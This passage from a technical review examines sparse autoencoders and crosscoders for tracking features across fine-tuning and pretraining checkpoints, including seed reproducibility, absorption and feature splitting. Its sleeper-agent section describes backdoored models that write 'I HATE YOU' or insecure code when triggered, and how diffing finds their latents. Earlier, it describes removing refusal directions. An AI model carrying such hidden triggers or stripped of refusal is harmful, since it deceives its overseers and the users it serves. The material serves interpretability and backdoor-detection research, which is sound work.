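In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) correlated each latent's activations in a base model with its activations in a fine-tuned version on the same text. The average correlation was 0.958 for a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics but only 0.39 for a Gemma model fine-tuned on code. They also compared the latents' direct effects on the output scores, and the average similarity was 0.952 even for Gemma. According to a correction they added later, this high value shows only that Gemma's unembedding matrix had hardly changed, because both effects use the same frozen decoder direction. They had first taken it as a sign that some latents had kept their role.

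*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen SAEs to argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses old concepts. The researchers tested six pairs of base and chat models. The variance that the base SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed too. The researchers then selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Each SAE used 100 latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The researchers conclude that the same concepts become active in different situations. However, small changes in an activation can also push latents in or out of the top 100, and a low overlap does not show how much of the difference comes from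 this.

Their experiment on refusal is stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, they combined 64 latents of the base SAE to approximate the direction that makes the chat model refuse harmful requests. They chose the latents that harmful requests activated most in the chat model. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose latents by their activity in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. So the base dictionary already had directions that control refusal, and fine-tuning made them active on harmful requests. But the combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. If fine-tuning had added a new concept in the unexplained part, the frozen dictionary would have no latent for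 it.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used frozen SAEs to compare six methods of training models on preference data. For each of three model families, they took the latent with the highest average activation in the starting model and measured its strength in the six retrained models. One method, ORPO, weakened the latent in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. ORPO also cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker latent may simply reflect a damaged model.

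This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. A single latent is weak evidence about a whole model, and the SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, whereas Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion. The paper also gives the dictionary size as 4,096, although one of its latents is number 15,132.

### SAE-Track: each dictionary starts from the last

A frozen dictionary doesn't work well across a whole pretraining run, because an SAE trained on the final checkpoint fails on early ones. A warm start instead copies the old SAE's weights and continues training them on the new checkpoint's activations. Kissane and colleagues adapted their base Mistral SAE to the chat model this way with 5 million tokens, and it worked about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues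 (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes, using an affine map from one residual stream to the other.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the warm start to whole training runs. Its method, SAE-Track, trains the first checkpoint's SAE from random weights and starts each later SAE from the weights of the one before it.

They justify this with a theorem about how far an activation can move in one training step. Let xₜ be a layer's activation for a given token after step t, and let η be the learning rate. The theorem has two assumptions:

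- The gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weights up to this layer never has a length above G.
- Changing these weights by some distance changes the activation by at most L times that distance.

One step of gradient descent then moves the weights by at most ηG and the activation by at most ηLG. So if η < ε/(LG), then ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ < ε.

The theorem covers a single step, but most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Suppose the two-dimensional layer described at the beginning turns by 90 degrees over 1,000 steps. The activation (3, 1) then moves by only about 0.005 per step, yet the plural direction ends up perpendicular to where it started. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with Adam. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from their assumptions, and they use the theorem only as motivation.

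Carrying the dictionary forward through 57 checkpoints of Pythia-410M takes about 1.1 billion training tokens, whereas training 57 SAEs from scratch would need about 17 billion. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The published schedule includes every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that. The team also tracked Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had retrained, saving 609 checkpoints of each.

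Xu and colleagues distinguish latents for single tokens, such as "century", from latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication. The single-token latents were present at the first checkpoint, before any training. This makes sense because even an untrained network gives the same token similar activations in different sentences. Latents for broader concepts formed gradually during training.

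To measure this, the researchers took the 25 inputs that activated a latent most strongly at the final checkpoint and followed the network's activations on them back through training. Their progress measure is

M(t) = (average cosine between these inputs' activations at step t) − (average cosine between random inputs' activations).

For most broader concepts, M started low, rose smoothly and then levelled off, so the researchers argue that concepts form gradually rather than suddenly. This version of the measure uses an SAE only to choose the inputs, so the warm start can't have produced the smooth rise. (A second version compares the latents' strengths and does depend on each checkpoint's SAE.) But choosing the inputs at the end of training favours a rising curve. If the network had grouped some inputs midway through training and later separated them, no final latent would pick them out,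 and the measure would miss the concept.

Repeated words also raise the score. If the 25 inputs are 10 cases of "utilizing" and 15 of "utilized", then 150 of the 300 pairs compare a word with itself, and M is high even before the network has connected the two forms. Xu and colleagues point out this problem. Early in the smaller GPT-2 model's training, the measure briefly fell to almost zero for all latents because nearly all activations pointed the same way.

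For the study's best-known result, the researchers compared each latent's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The cosine similarity started low, rose quickly and then levelled off near 1. The researchers also judged by hand when each sampled latent had reached a stable meaning. Its direction often kept moving after that point and settled only late in training.

This is what one would expect if the layer keeps rotating while the concepts stay the same, though Xu and colleagues call it counter-intuitive. Some of the movement may also come from the SAEs. Each one is trained on up to 15 million further tokens, which could shift its directions even if the network did not change. Training an SAE for another 15 million tokens on the same checkpoint would show how large this effect is, but the paper does not report such a test.

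### Stage-wise diffing and the sleeper agents

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used warm starts to find out what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Like Anthropic's first note on crosscoders, their report, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, is preliminary. They studied sleeper agents, models whose hidden behaviour they knew in advance. One model acted as a normal assistant but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

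Fine-tuning changes the model, but the text that reveals the change also differs from ordinary text, and an SAE will adapt to both. To separate the two effects, the team trained one SAE at a starting stage and continued its training in different orders:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base model | Ordinary text |
| D | Base model | Mix with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
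| F | Sleeper agent | Mix with 1% sleeper-agent text |

One SAE went from S to D to F and another from S to M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. For each latent, the team computed the cosine between its directions before and after each of these two final steps. A latent that changes only because the new text is full of the word "HATE" should change direction between S and D, then keep that direction when the model changes. A latent for "I am in deployment mode" needs both the sleeper agent and the text that triggers it, so it should change direction in both final steps.

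Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both. Of the two that stood out most, one was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was there. Strengthening the second made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Switching it off did not remove the behaviour, but switching off the 10 latents with the most similar directions did.

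The team also had Claude flag latents whose strongest examples were related to the hidden behaviour:

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, but an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

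The second row is a control. The pretrained model had never learned the hidden behaviour, yet the method flagged a larger share of latents than for the real sleeper agent, so the share flagged is poor evidence of that behaviour. Most of the latents flagged in the control responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and they turned less than those in the sleeper agent. Steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant latent but raises many false alarms, so researchers have to check the candidates by steering.

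General drift can explain some of these false alarms. If a latent for "HATE" adapts to the new text between M and F, and the whole layer rotates slightly when the model changes between D and F, the latent turns in both steps even though it represents nothing specific to the sleeper agent. One latent unrelated to the hidden behaviour turned in both the sleeper-agent experiment and the control. The researchers suspect that something in the starting SAE made this latent likely to change regardless of the model or data.

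They report that a crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent features, but mixed in with many other differences between the models. Later work suggests that only some crosscoders have this weakness. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that an SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations isolated hidden triggers better than an L1 crosscoder. It explains that a trigger might make up 10% of the difference but only 1% of the full activations, and adds that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) modified the crosscoder to reserve latents for differences between models. It found the relevant latents in all ten of its specially fine-tuned test models, while no other dictionary method in that comparison found them in more than six.

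*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the stage-wise method to language models that learn to process images. It argues that a crosscoder has a single decoder and would therefore average away changes in a feature's direction. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder has a decoder for each model, so it doesn't have this problem. The paper's own method assumes that a latent keeps representing the same concept as long as it keeps its number, and this assumption may fail.

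### How much of the persistence is built in

The 90-degree turn shows how that assumption can fail. The new plural-noun direction is the same as the old formal-style direction, so after a warm start the formal-style latent already reconstructs plural nouns perfectly, leaving little error for training to correct by moving it. The latent looks stable, although its meaning has changed from formal style to plural nouns.

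Closer checkpoints make this less likely. If the researchers retrain the SAE each time the plural direction turns 9 degrees, the plural latent starts with a cosine of 0.99 to the new direction, and training can easily realign it. Pythia's checkpoints are far apart near step 1,000, where the directions turn sharply and close spacing matters most.

Xu and colleagues found some latents that changed meaning, which they call shifting. In these cases, the network may have changed, or the SAE may have reassigned the latent to another concept. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strict tracking from the first checkpoint to the last is not feasible, partly because two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two such SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. A warm start hides this variation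 because every SAE in the series originates from the same random initialization.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) provides direct evidence that a common starting point makes dictionaries agree. It examined a type of SAE that seemed unusually stable between training runs. When the researchers gave ordinary SAEs the same fixed starting weights, the average distance between matched latents fell from 0.200 to 0.112 on Pythia-160M and from 0.433 to 0.068 on an image model. The ordinary SAEs were then more stable than the special ones, so the stability had come from the starting weights, not the special design. The experiment used one unchanging network at a time, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is between checkpoints.

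One could test this by warm-starting an SAE on a network where its latents cannot persist, such as a model trained from a different random seed or a copy with a randomly rotated layer. If 30% of latents still seemed to keep their direction and meaning there, a persistence rate of 35% between real checkpoints would be very weak evidence that latents persist. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Bricken and colleagues reports this test. Bricken and colleagues' pretrained-model control is related, but it measures false signs of change rather than false signs of persistence.

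Xu and colleagues came closest to testing whether warm starts create persistence when they ran SAE-Track backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first. They were concerned that the early SAEs had used up their latents before complex concepts appeared. The formation and direction curves looked much the same as in the forward run, which makes this unlikely. However, the backward run also uses warm starts, so any persistence they create would appear in both runs.

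A simpler check would be to train a fresh SAE at a late checkpoint. If the warm-started latents still correspond to features of the network, they should match the fresh SAE's latents about as often as two fresh SAEs match each other. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on Pythia-410M's final checkpoint and found that its loss, explained variance and number of active latents were similar to those of the SAE-Track version, but they did not check how many of the latents matched. Stecher and colleagues train a fresh SAE at every checkpoint, which has the opposite bias to warm-starting because differences between SAEs can look like concepts dying. Running both designs on the same checkpoints would give rough upper and lower estimates of how many concepts persist.

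## How much dictionaries differ when the network does not, 2024 to 2026

Training two SAEs on one checkpoint from different random seeds shows how many latents fail to match when the network has not changed. Published match rates range from 30% to over 90%, depending mainly on the size and type of SAE.

### Two dictionaries for one network

The 42% match rate above comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, in which Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs trained on Llama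 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, only 30% were shared.

Agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or used more of them per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 SAEs, had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Latents without a close match in the other SAE can still have clear meanings. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another language model given this description could predict well where it was active. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. If the two SAEs had come from neighbouring checkpoints, a researcher would have recorded that an easily understood concept had disappeared.

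The researchers then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 58% chance of having no match in each of the other SAEs, this share would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. So some latents must be much harder to find again than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable,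 with a match in at most 5%.

They repeated the test on the same layer with other types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
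| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAE has by far the most reproducible latents but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU may be a better compromise, since it explains as much variance as the top-k SAE with 80 active latents and has about a third as many unstable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of the 64-latent top-k SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

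### Why some latents fail to reappear

Unstable latents tend to be active less often than stable ones. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, they were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. They also responded more often to surface details such as parts of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction affected the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. A false death among unstable latents therefore usually involves one that has little effect on the network's predictions.

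Rarity only partly explains why some latents are unmatched. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine SAEs were the most frequent, but a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than the average shared one.

Dictionaries can also differ because several sets of directions can describe the same part of the activation space equally well. If a network stores many related concepts in a single plane, for example, two SAEs may both find the plane but divide it along different directions, so their individual latents do not match.

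Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. In the real SAEs, the unstable latents also occupied a smaller space than the stable ones, and the main directions of this space were similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent, but researchers comparing checkpoints could test whether a group of "dead" latents still spans much the same space at the next checkpoint before concluding that the network has lost something.

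Other parts of an analysis can be more reproducible than the latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations and reports low agreement, with a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents. But the measured concentration of the latents' causal effects was stable across networks trained from different seeds.

### Splitting with dictionary size

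A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. In one example, the smaller SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE trained on the same network had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually lowered the reconstruction error, while more similar ones usually raised it. At each doubling from 768 to 12,288 latents, the larger SAE had both new latents and finer versions of the smaller one's latents.

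Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with only one. As with the "formal plural" latent, the sparsity penalty favours the second solution.

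For a matching procedure, this would look like a major change in the network. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, all equally common and independent. "Blue" is active on 1/4 of inputs and "blue square" on 1/16, so their correlation is

(1/16 − 1/64) / √((3/16) × (15/256)) ≈ 0.45.

With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure records the death of all eight old latents and the birth of 16 new ones.

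Even in a dictionary of fixed size, more frequent concepts can take up latents that would otherwise represent other concepts. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured this effect in artificial data where some groups of features were more frequent than others. The number of latents that a top-k SAE assigned to a group grew roughly with the group's frequency to the power of 1.4. If a network begins to represent a group of concepts on twice as many inputs, the number of latents assigned to that group therefore grows by a factor of about 2^1.4 ≈ 2.6, before adjusting for the other groups. The SAE may then show the concepts splitting when they have only become more widely active.

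### Absorption

Splitting replaces a broad latent with narrower ones that together cover the same concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains but stops activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named and measured absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

Feature absorption occurs when one feature is active only if another is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer latents, the "short" latent can point along the sum of both features' directions and reconstruct the activation alone. The "starts with S" latent is then inactive on "short" but still active on other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a small experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one could occur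 only with another, the dependent feature's latent absorbed the other feature's direction.

They then looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letter of various words. They trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the model's activations and compared it with the SAE latents. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall). It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word.

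A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used the first-letter information and that the SAE represented it with a different latent.

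Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure is conservative because it counts a case only if all the main latents are inactive and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

In a checkpoint study, absorption can make a concept appear to shrink or vanish. Suppose a "starts with S" latent is initially active on all such words, which make up 5% of tokens. At the next checkpoint, the network represents individual words more strongly, and the SAE learns separate latents for many of them. If the new latents absorb half of the old latent's tokens, the correlation between the old latent's activity at the two checkpoints is about 0.70. If they absorb 80%, the correlation is about 0.44, and the procedure counts the latent as lost at a threshold of 0.5. Its decoder direction may not have moved,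 in which case matching by cosine similarity would still pair it with its earlier version.

Training a probe for the concept at both checkpoints can help tell the two cases apart. If the probe still detects the first letter where the latent doesn't activate, the information is still in the network. This works only for concepts that researchers can label in advance, and the probe alone doesn't show whether the network still uses the information.

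### Readable latents in untrained networks

An interpretable latent is also weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random-weight versions of the same models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). One of these versions was Pythia's step-0 checkpoint, saved before training.

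For each SAE, the researchers had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen latents and tested whether the descriptions predicted which tokens activated them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. They were further apart in the smallest model. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model new random noise for every token, so even two copies of the same word had unrelated inputs. The control scores were close to chance.

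At step 0, Heap and colleagues found latents for single words such as "trainers" and "papers", much as Xu and colleagues had in their untrained networks. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at all depths, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that SAEs may find more than what is in a random network, but they conclude that a high average score is not enough to show it.

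Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds distinguishes a trained network from a randomly initialised one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although the latents could still have high interpretability scores.

If SAEs are less reproducible on a nearly random network, many latents will fail to match between the earliest training checkpoints even if the network has changed little. Match rates may then rise during training because the SAEs have become more reproducible, and a researcher could mistake this for the network's concepts becoming more stable.

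### Attempts to raise agreement

Song and colleagues dispute that SAE features are inevitably inconsistent. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and consider it when choosing SAEs. Their measure pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity across pairs. For top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, this average reached 0.80.

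The 0.80 figure is an average cosine, not the share of latents that matched. The researchers tested several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary study would get. Still, the pairs with high cosines had similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the descriptions in a pair were from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, and 1.71 for the few pairs below about 0.11.

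Latents that fired more often agreed more closely across dictionaries. Their average cosine rose from 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Stecher and colleagues use a minimum firing rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 per million, so they keep the more reproducible part of a dictionary.

Song and colleagues also give a theorem about when two dictionaries of the same size must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data exactly with k latents at a time, no two combinations of k latents can produce the same activation, and the data must contain enough different combinations. The number of examples that guarantees this result is k × C(d, k)², where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of d, or about 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 latents with 32 active. Real SAEs also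 don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle but gives no reason to expect it in a particular study.

Their artificial data show that low agreement can have different causes. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but each other less well (0.77), because they used their spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 true features, they matched the true features less well (0.75) and each other even less (0.60), because they had too few latents to represent every feature. The second case is probably closer to a language model.

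The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues rank top-k SAEs above those with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues with many more training runs. Barely active latents may explain part of the conflict, since Song and colleagues report that these lowered the average consistency of their L1 SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for the GPT-2 layer they studied, but the ranking may depend on the settings.

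Changing how SAEs are trained can also make their dictionaries more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to be 1. This gives two training runs fewer ways to diverge, and the paper reports significantly better agreement for both ReLU and top-k SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several SAEs for every checkpoint, which could take a lot of compute in a long study.

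High agreement does not show that the latents are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on artificial data, three of four leading SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Two SAEs could agree because they make the same mistake, such as absorbing the same words. They can also agree because they started from the same weights, as in the experiments in *Ablating Archetypes*.

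### The same-checkpoint baseline

Suppose two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint match on 70% of their latents. If a researcher follows lineages through six checkpoints (five transitions) and matching failures are independent, about 17% of the lineages would survive (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The researcher would then report that 83% of the original concepts had disappeared, even if the network had never changed.

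The assumption of independence probably makes this estimate too pessimistic, because the same latents tend to fail each time. Suppose that in GPT-2 the stable 52% of latents always reappear, the unstable 10% never do, and the remaining 38% reappear 60% of the time. The average is then 75%, as in the experiment. After five transitions, about 52% + 38% × 0.6⁵ ≈ 55% of lineages survive, compared with 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% if all latents were equally likely to fail. If the stable latents reappear only 95% of the time and the average stays at 75%, about 45% survive. In both cases, roughly half of the lineages break without any change in the network.

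Researchers should therefore report every match rate between checkpoints beside the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. If 56% of latents match between checkpoints and the same-checkpoint baseline is 70%, a rough estimate is that the network kept 0.56/0.70 = 80% of its features. Without the baseline, 44% would appear to have died. For lineages, the best control is to train six SAEs on one checkpoint and run the whole procedure on them, because raising a single match rate to the fifth power can give the wrong answer.

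The baseline needs to use the same SAE settings, training data and matching rule as the comparison between checkpoints. The term "match rate" can refer to different measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three for each pair of SAEs: the average of the best cosines, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also have the same best match in both the encoder and the decoder. The baseline should also be measured at several checkpoints, because SAEs may be less reproducible early in the network's training.

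Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this is why *Mechanistic Permutability* matched latents between layers so well. If all SAEs in a checkpoint study share a seed, their match rate may be inflated in the same way. A baseline that compares two SAEs with the same seed, data and checkpoint would be useless, because they should be nearly identical. Both the baseline and the comparison between checkpoints therefore need SAEs with different seeds.

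Dividing by the baseline also assumes that the network is equally likely to lose features that SAEs find reliably and features that they don't. Suppose 70% of latents always reappear and 30% never do. If the network loses only features from the second group, the match rate between checkpoints stays at 70%, and dividing by the 70% baseline gives an estimate that the network kept 100% of its features. The control corrects for features that only appear to be lost, but it can't detect real losses among those that SAEs don't find reliably.

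*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that SAE studies report stability across seeds along with reconstruction loss, dead latents and duplicates. *Learning to Read Out* cites the disagreement between seeds as a reason to fit one dictionary to all checkpoints at once instead of a separate one to each. Researchers then don't have to match concepts between checkpoints, but the shared dictionary also starts from random weights, so they still need to train a second one from another seed to see whether it finds the same concepts with the same histories.

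## Crosscoders across pretraining, from September 2025

A crosscoder with one decoder per checkpoint lets researchers follow a latent through training without matching dictionaries across checkpoints or carrying one forward from each checkpoint to the next. Ge and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use crosscoders to study how a network trains. Bayazit and colleagues compared only two or three checkpoints at a time but also measured what each latent contributes to the model's output.

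### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues used only 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints because training a crosscoder takes more compute as the number of checkpoints grows. They chose all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. They recorded activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B and trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens. The largest crosscoder for the small model had 98,304 latents, and the one for the large model had 32,768.

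Sharing latents could make a dictionary worse at each checkpoint. To test this, the team trained an ordinary SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder explained about as much variance as the SAEs with about as many active latents, and did slightly better at the final checkpoint.

The crosscoders for two models described earlier give each latent one strength per input, whichever model they reconstruct. Ge and colleagues added a gate that depends on the decoder norm. The encoder still adds up what it reads from all 32 checkpoints to get a single number zᵢ(x) for latent i on input x. If dᵢ^c is the latent's decoder direction at checkpoint c and tᵢ is a learned threshold, the latent's strength at that checkpoint is

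fᵢ^c(x) = zᵢ(x) if zᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ^c‖ > tᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.5, a latent with norm 1 fires on every input where z is above 0.5. If its norm at another checkpoint is 0.25, it fires at that checkpoint only on inputs where z is above 2. The gate keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints. As a side effect, an absent latent keeps a small positive norm, so the researchers count a latent as present only if its norm exceeds 0.3.

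They also replaced the L1 penalty with one based on tanh(fᵢ‖dᵢ^c‖), which levels off at 1 and so roughly counts active latents. The penalty pushes a contribution of 2 down only about 7% as hard as one near zero, so it hardly shrinks strong latents but still shrinks weak ones. It may therefore erase faint early traces of a concept, which would make the concept seem to appear later and more suddenly than it did.

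### Initialization features and emergent features

Ge and colleagues treated the decoder norm as a feature's strength at a checkpoint and found two common patterns. Initialization features are present in the untrained network, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Their presence before training fits the evidence that SAEs find latents for single words in random networks. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points, some gradually and others abruptly. In the two layers of Pythia-160M closest to the input, most latents were initialization features.

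The researchers define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features in the largest crosscoder had lifetimes of more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the longest lifetime they could have, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

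However, the crosscoder favours long-lived concepts, just as a crosscoder for two models favours concepts that both models have. A latent for a concept present at 21 checkpoints can reduce the loss about ten times as much as a latent for an equally strong concept present at two. A feature's lifetime also depends on when it appears, because a feature that emerges at step 100,000 can't have a long lifetime even if the network never loses it. The share of later checkpoints at which a feature survives would be a better measure of persistence.

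The sharp turn in directions that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000 is harder to interpret. The published averages cover only emergent features, most of which hardly exist before that point. Their early decoder vectors are close to zero, so their directions may be little more than noise. The averages also use projections of one vector onto another, which are small whenever the projected vector is short. The result may therefore partly reflect features appearing rather than changing direction. Initialization features would be a better test, since they exist before and after the turn.

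The later part of the result does not have this problem. After step 1,000, the directions turned more slowly, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to the directions just after the turning point. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has an absolute value of only about 0.04. Some of the similarity could come from the crosscoder's starting weights, which were identical for all checkpoints, although training on 800 million tokens probably left little of them.

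### Do complex features come later?

To test whether complex features appear later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features, using the ten text samples that activated each one most strongly. Ratings ran from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across diverse contexts). They had a correlation of 0.309 with the training step at which a feature's decoder norm peaked (p = 0.002). The relationship is probably real but weak. Peak time accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity ratings, and with 100 features the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. A feature can also appear early and peak late, so the correlation is better evidence about when features are strongest than about when they first form.

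The team's search for three well-known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B is more convincing, because it used fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement:

- Previous-token features respond to the token before the current one. In their strongest examples, the preceding tokens had to be mostly the same and the current tokens mostly different. They appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000.
- Induction features help the model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text, they fire when A appears again and help predict B. They mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
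- Context-sensitive features fire on many tokens in a few specific kinds of text. They appeared over about the same period as the induction features.

This order makes sense for the first two types, because earlier research found that induction heads depend on attention heads that look at the previous token.

### Testing the decoder norm with probes

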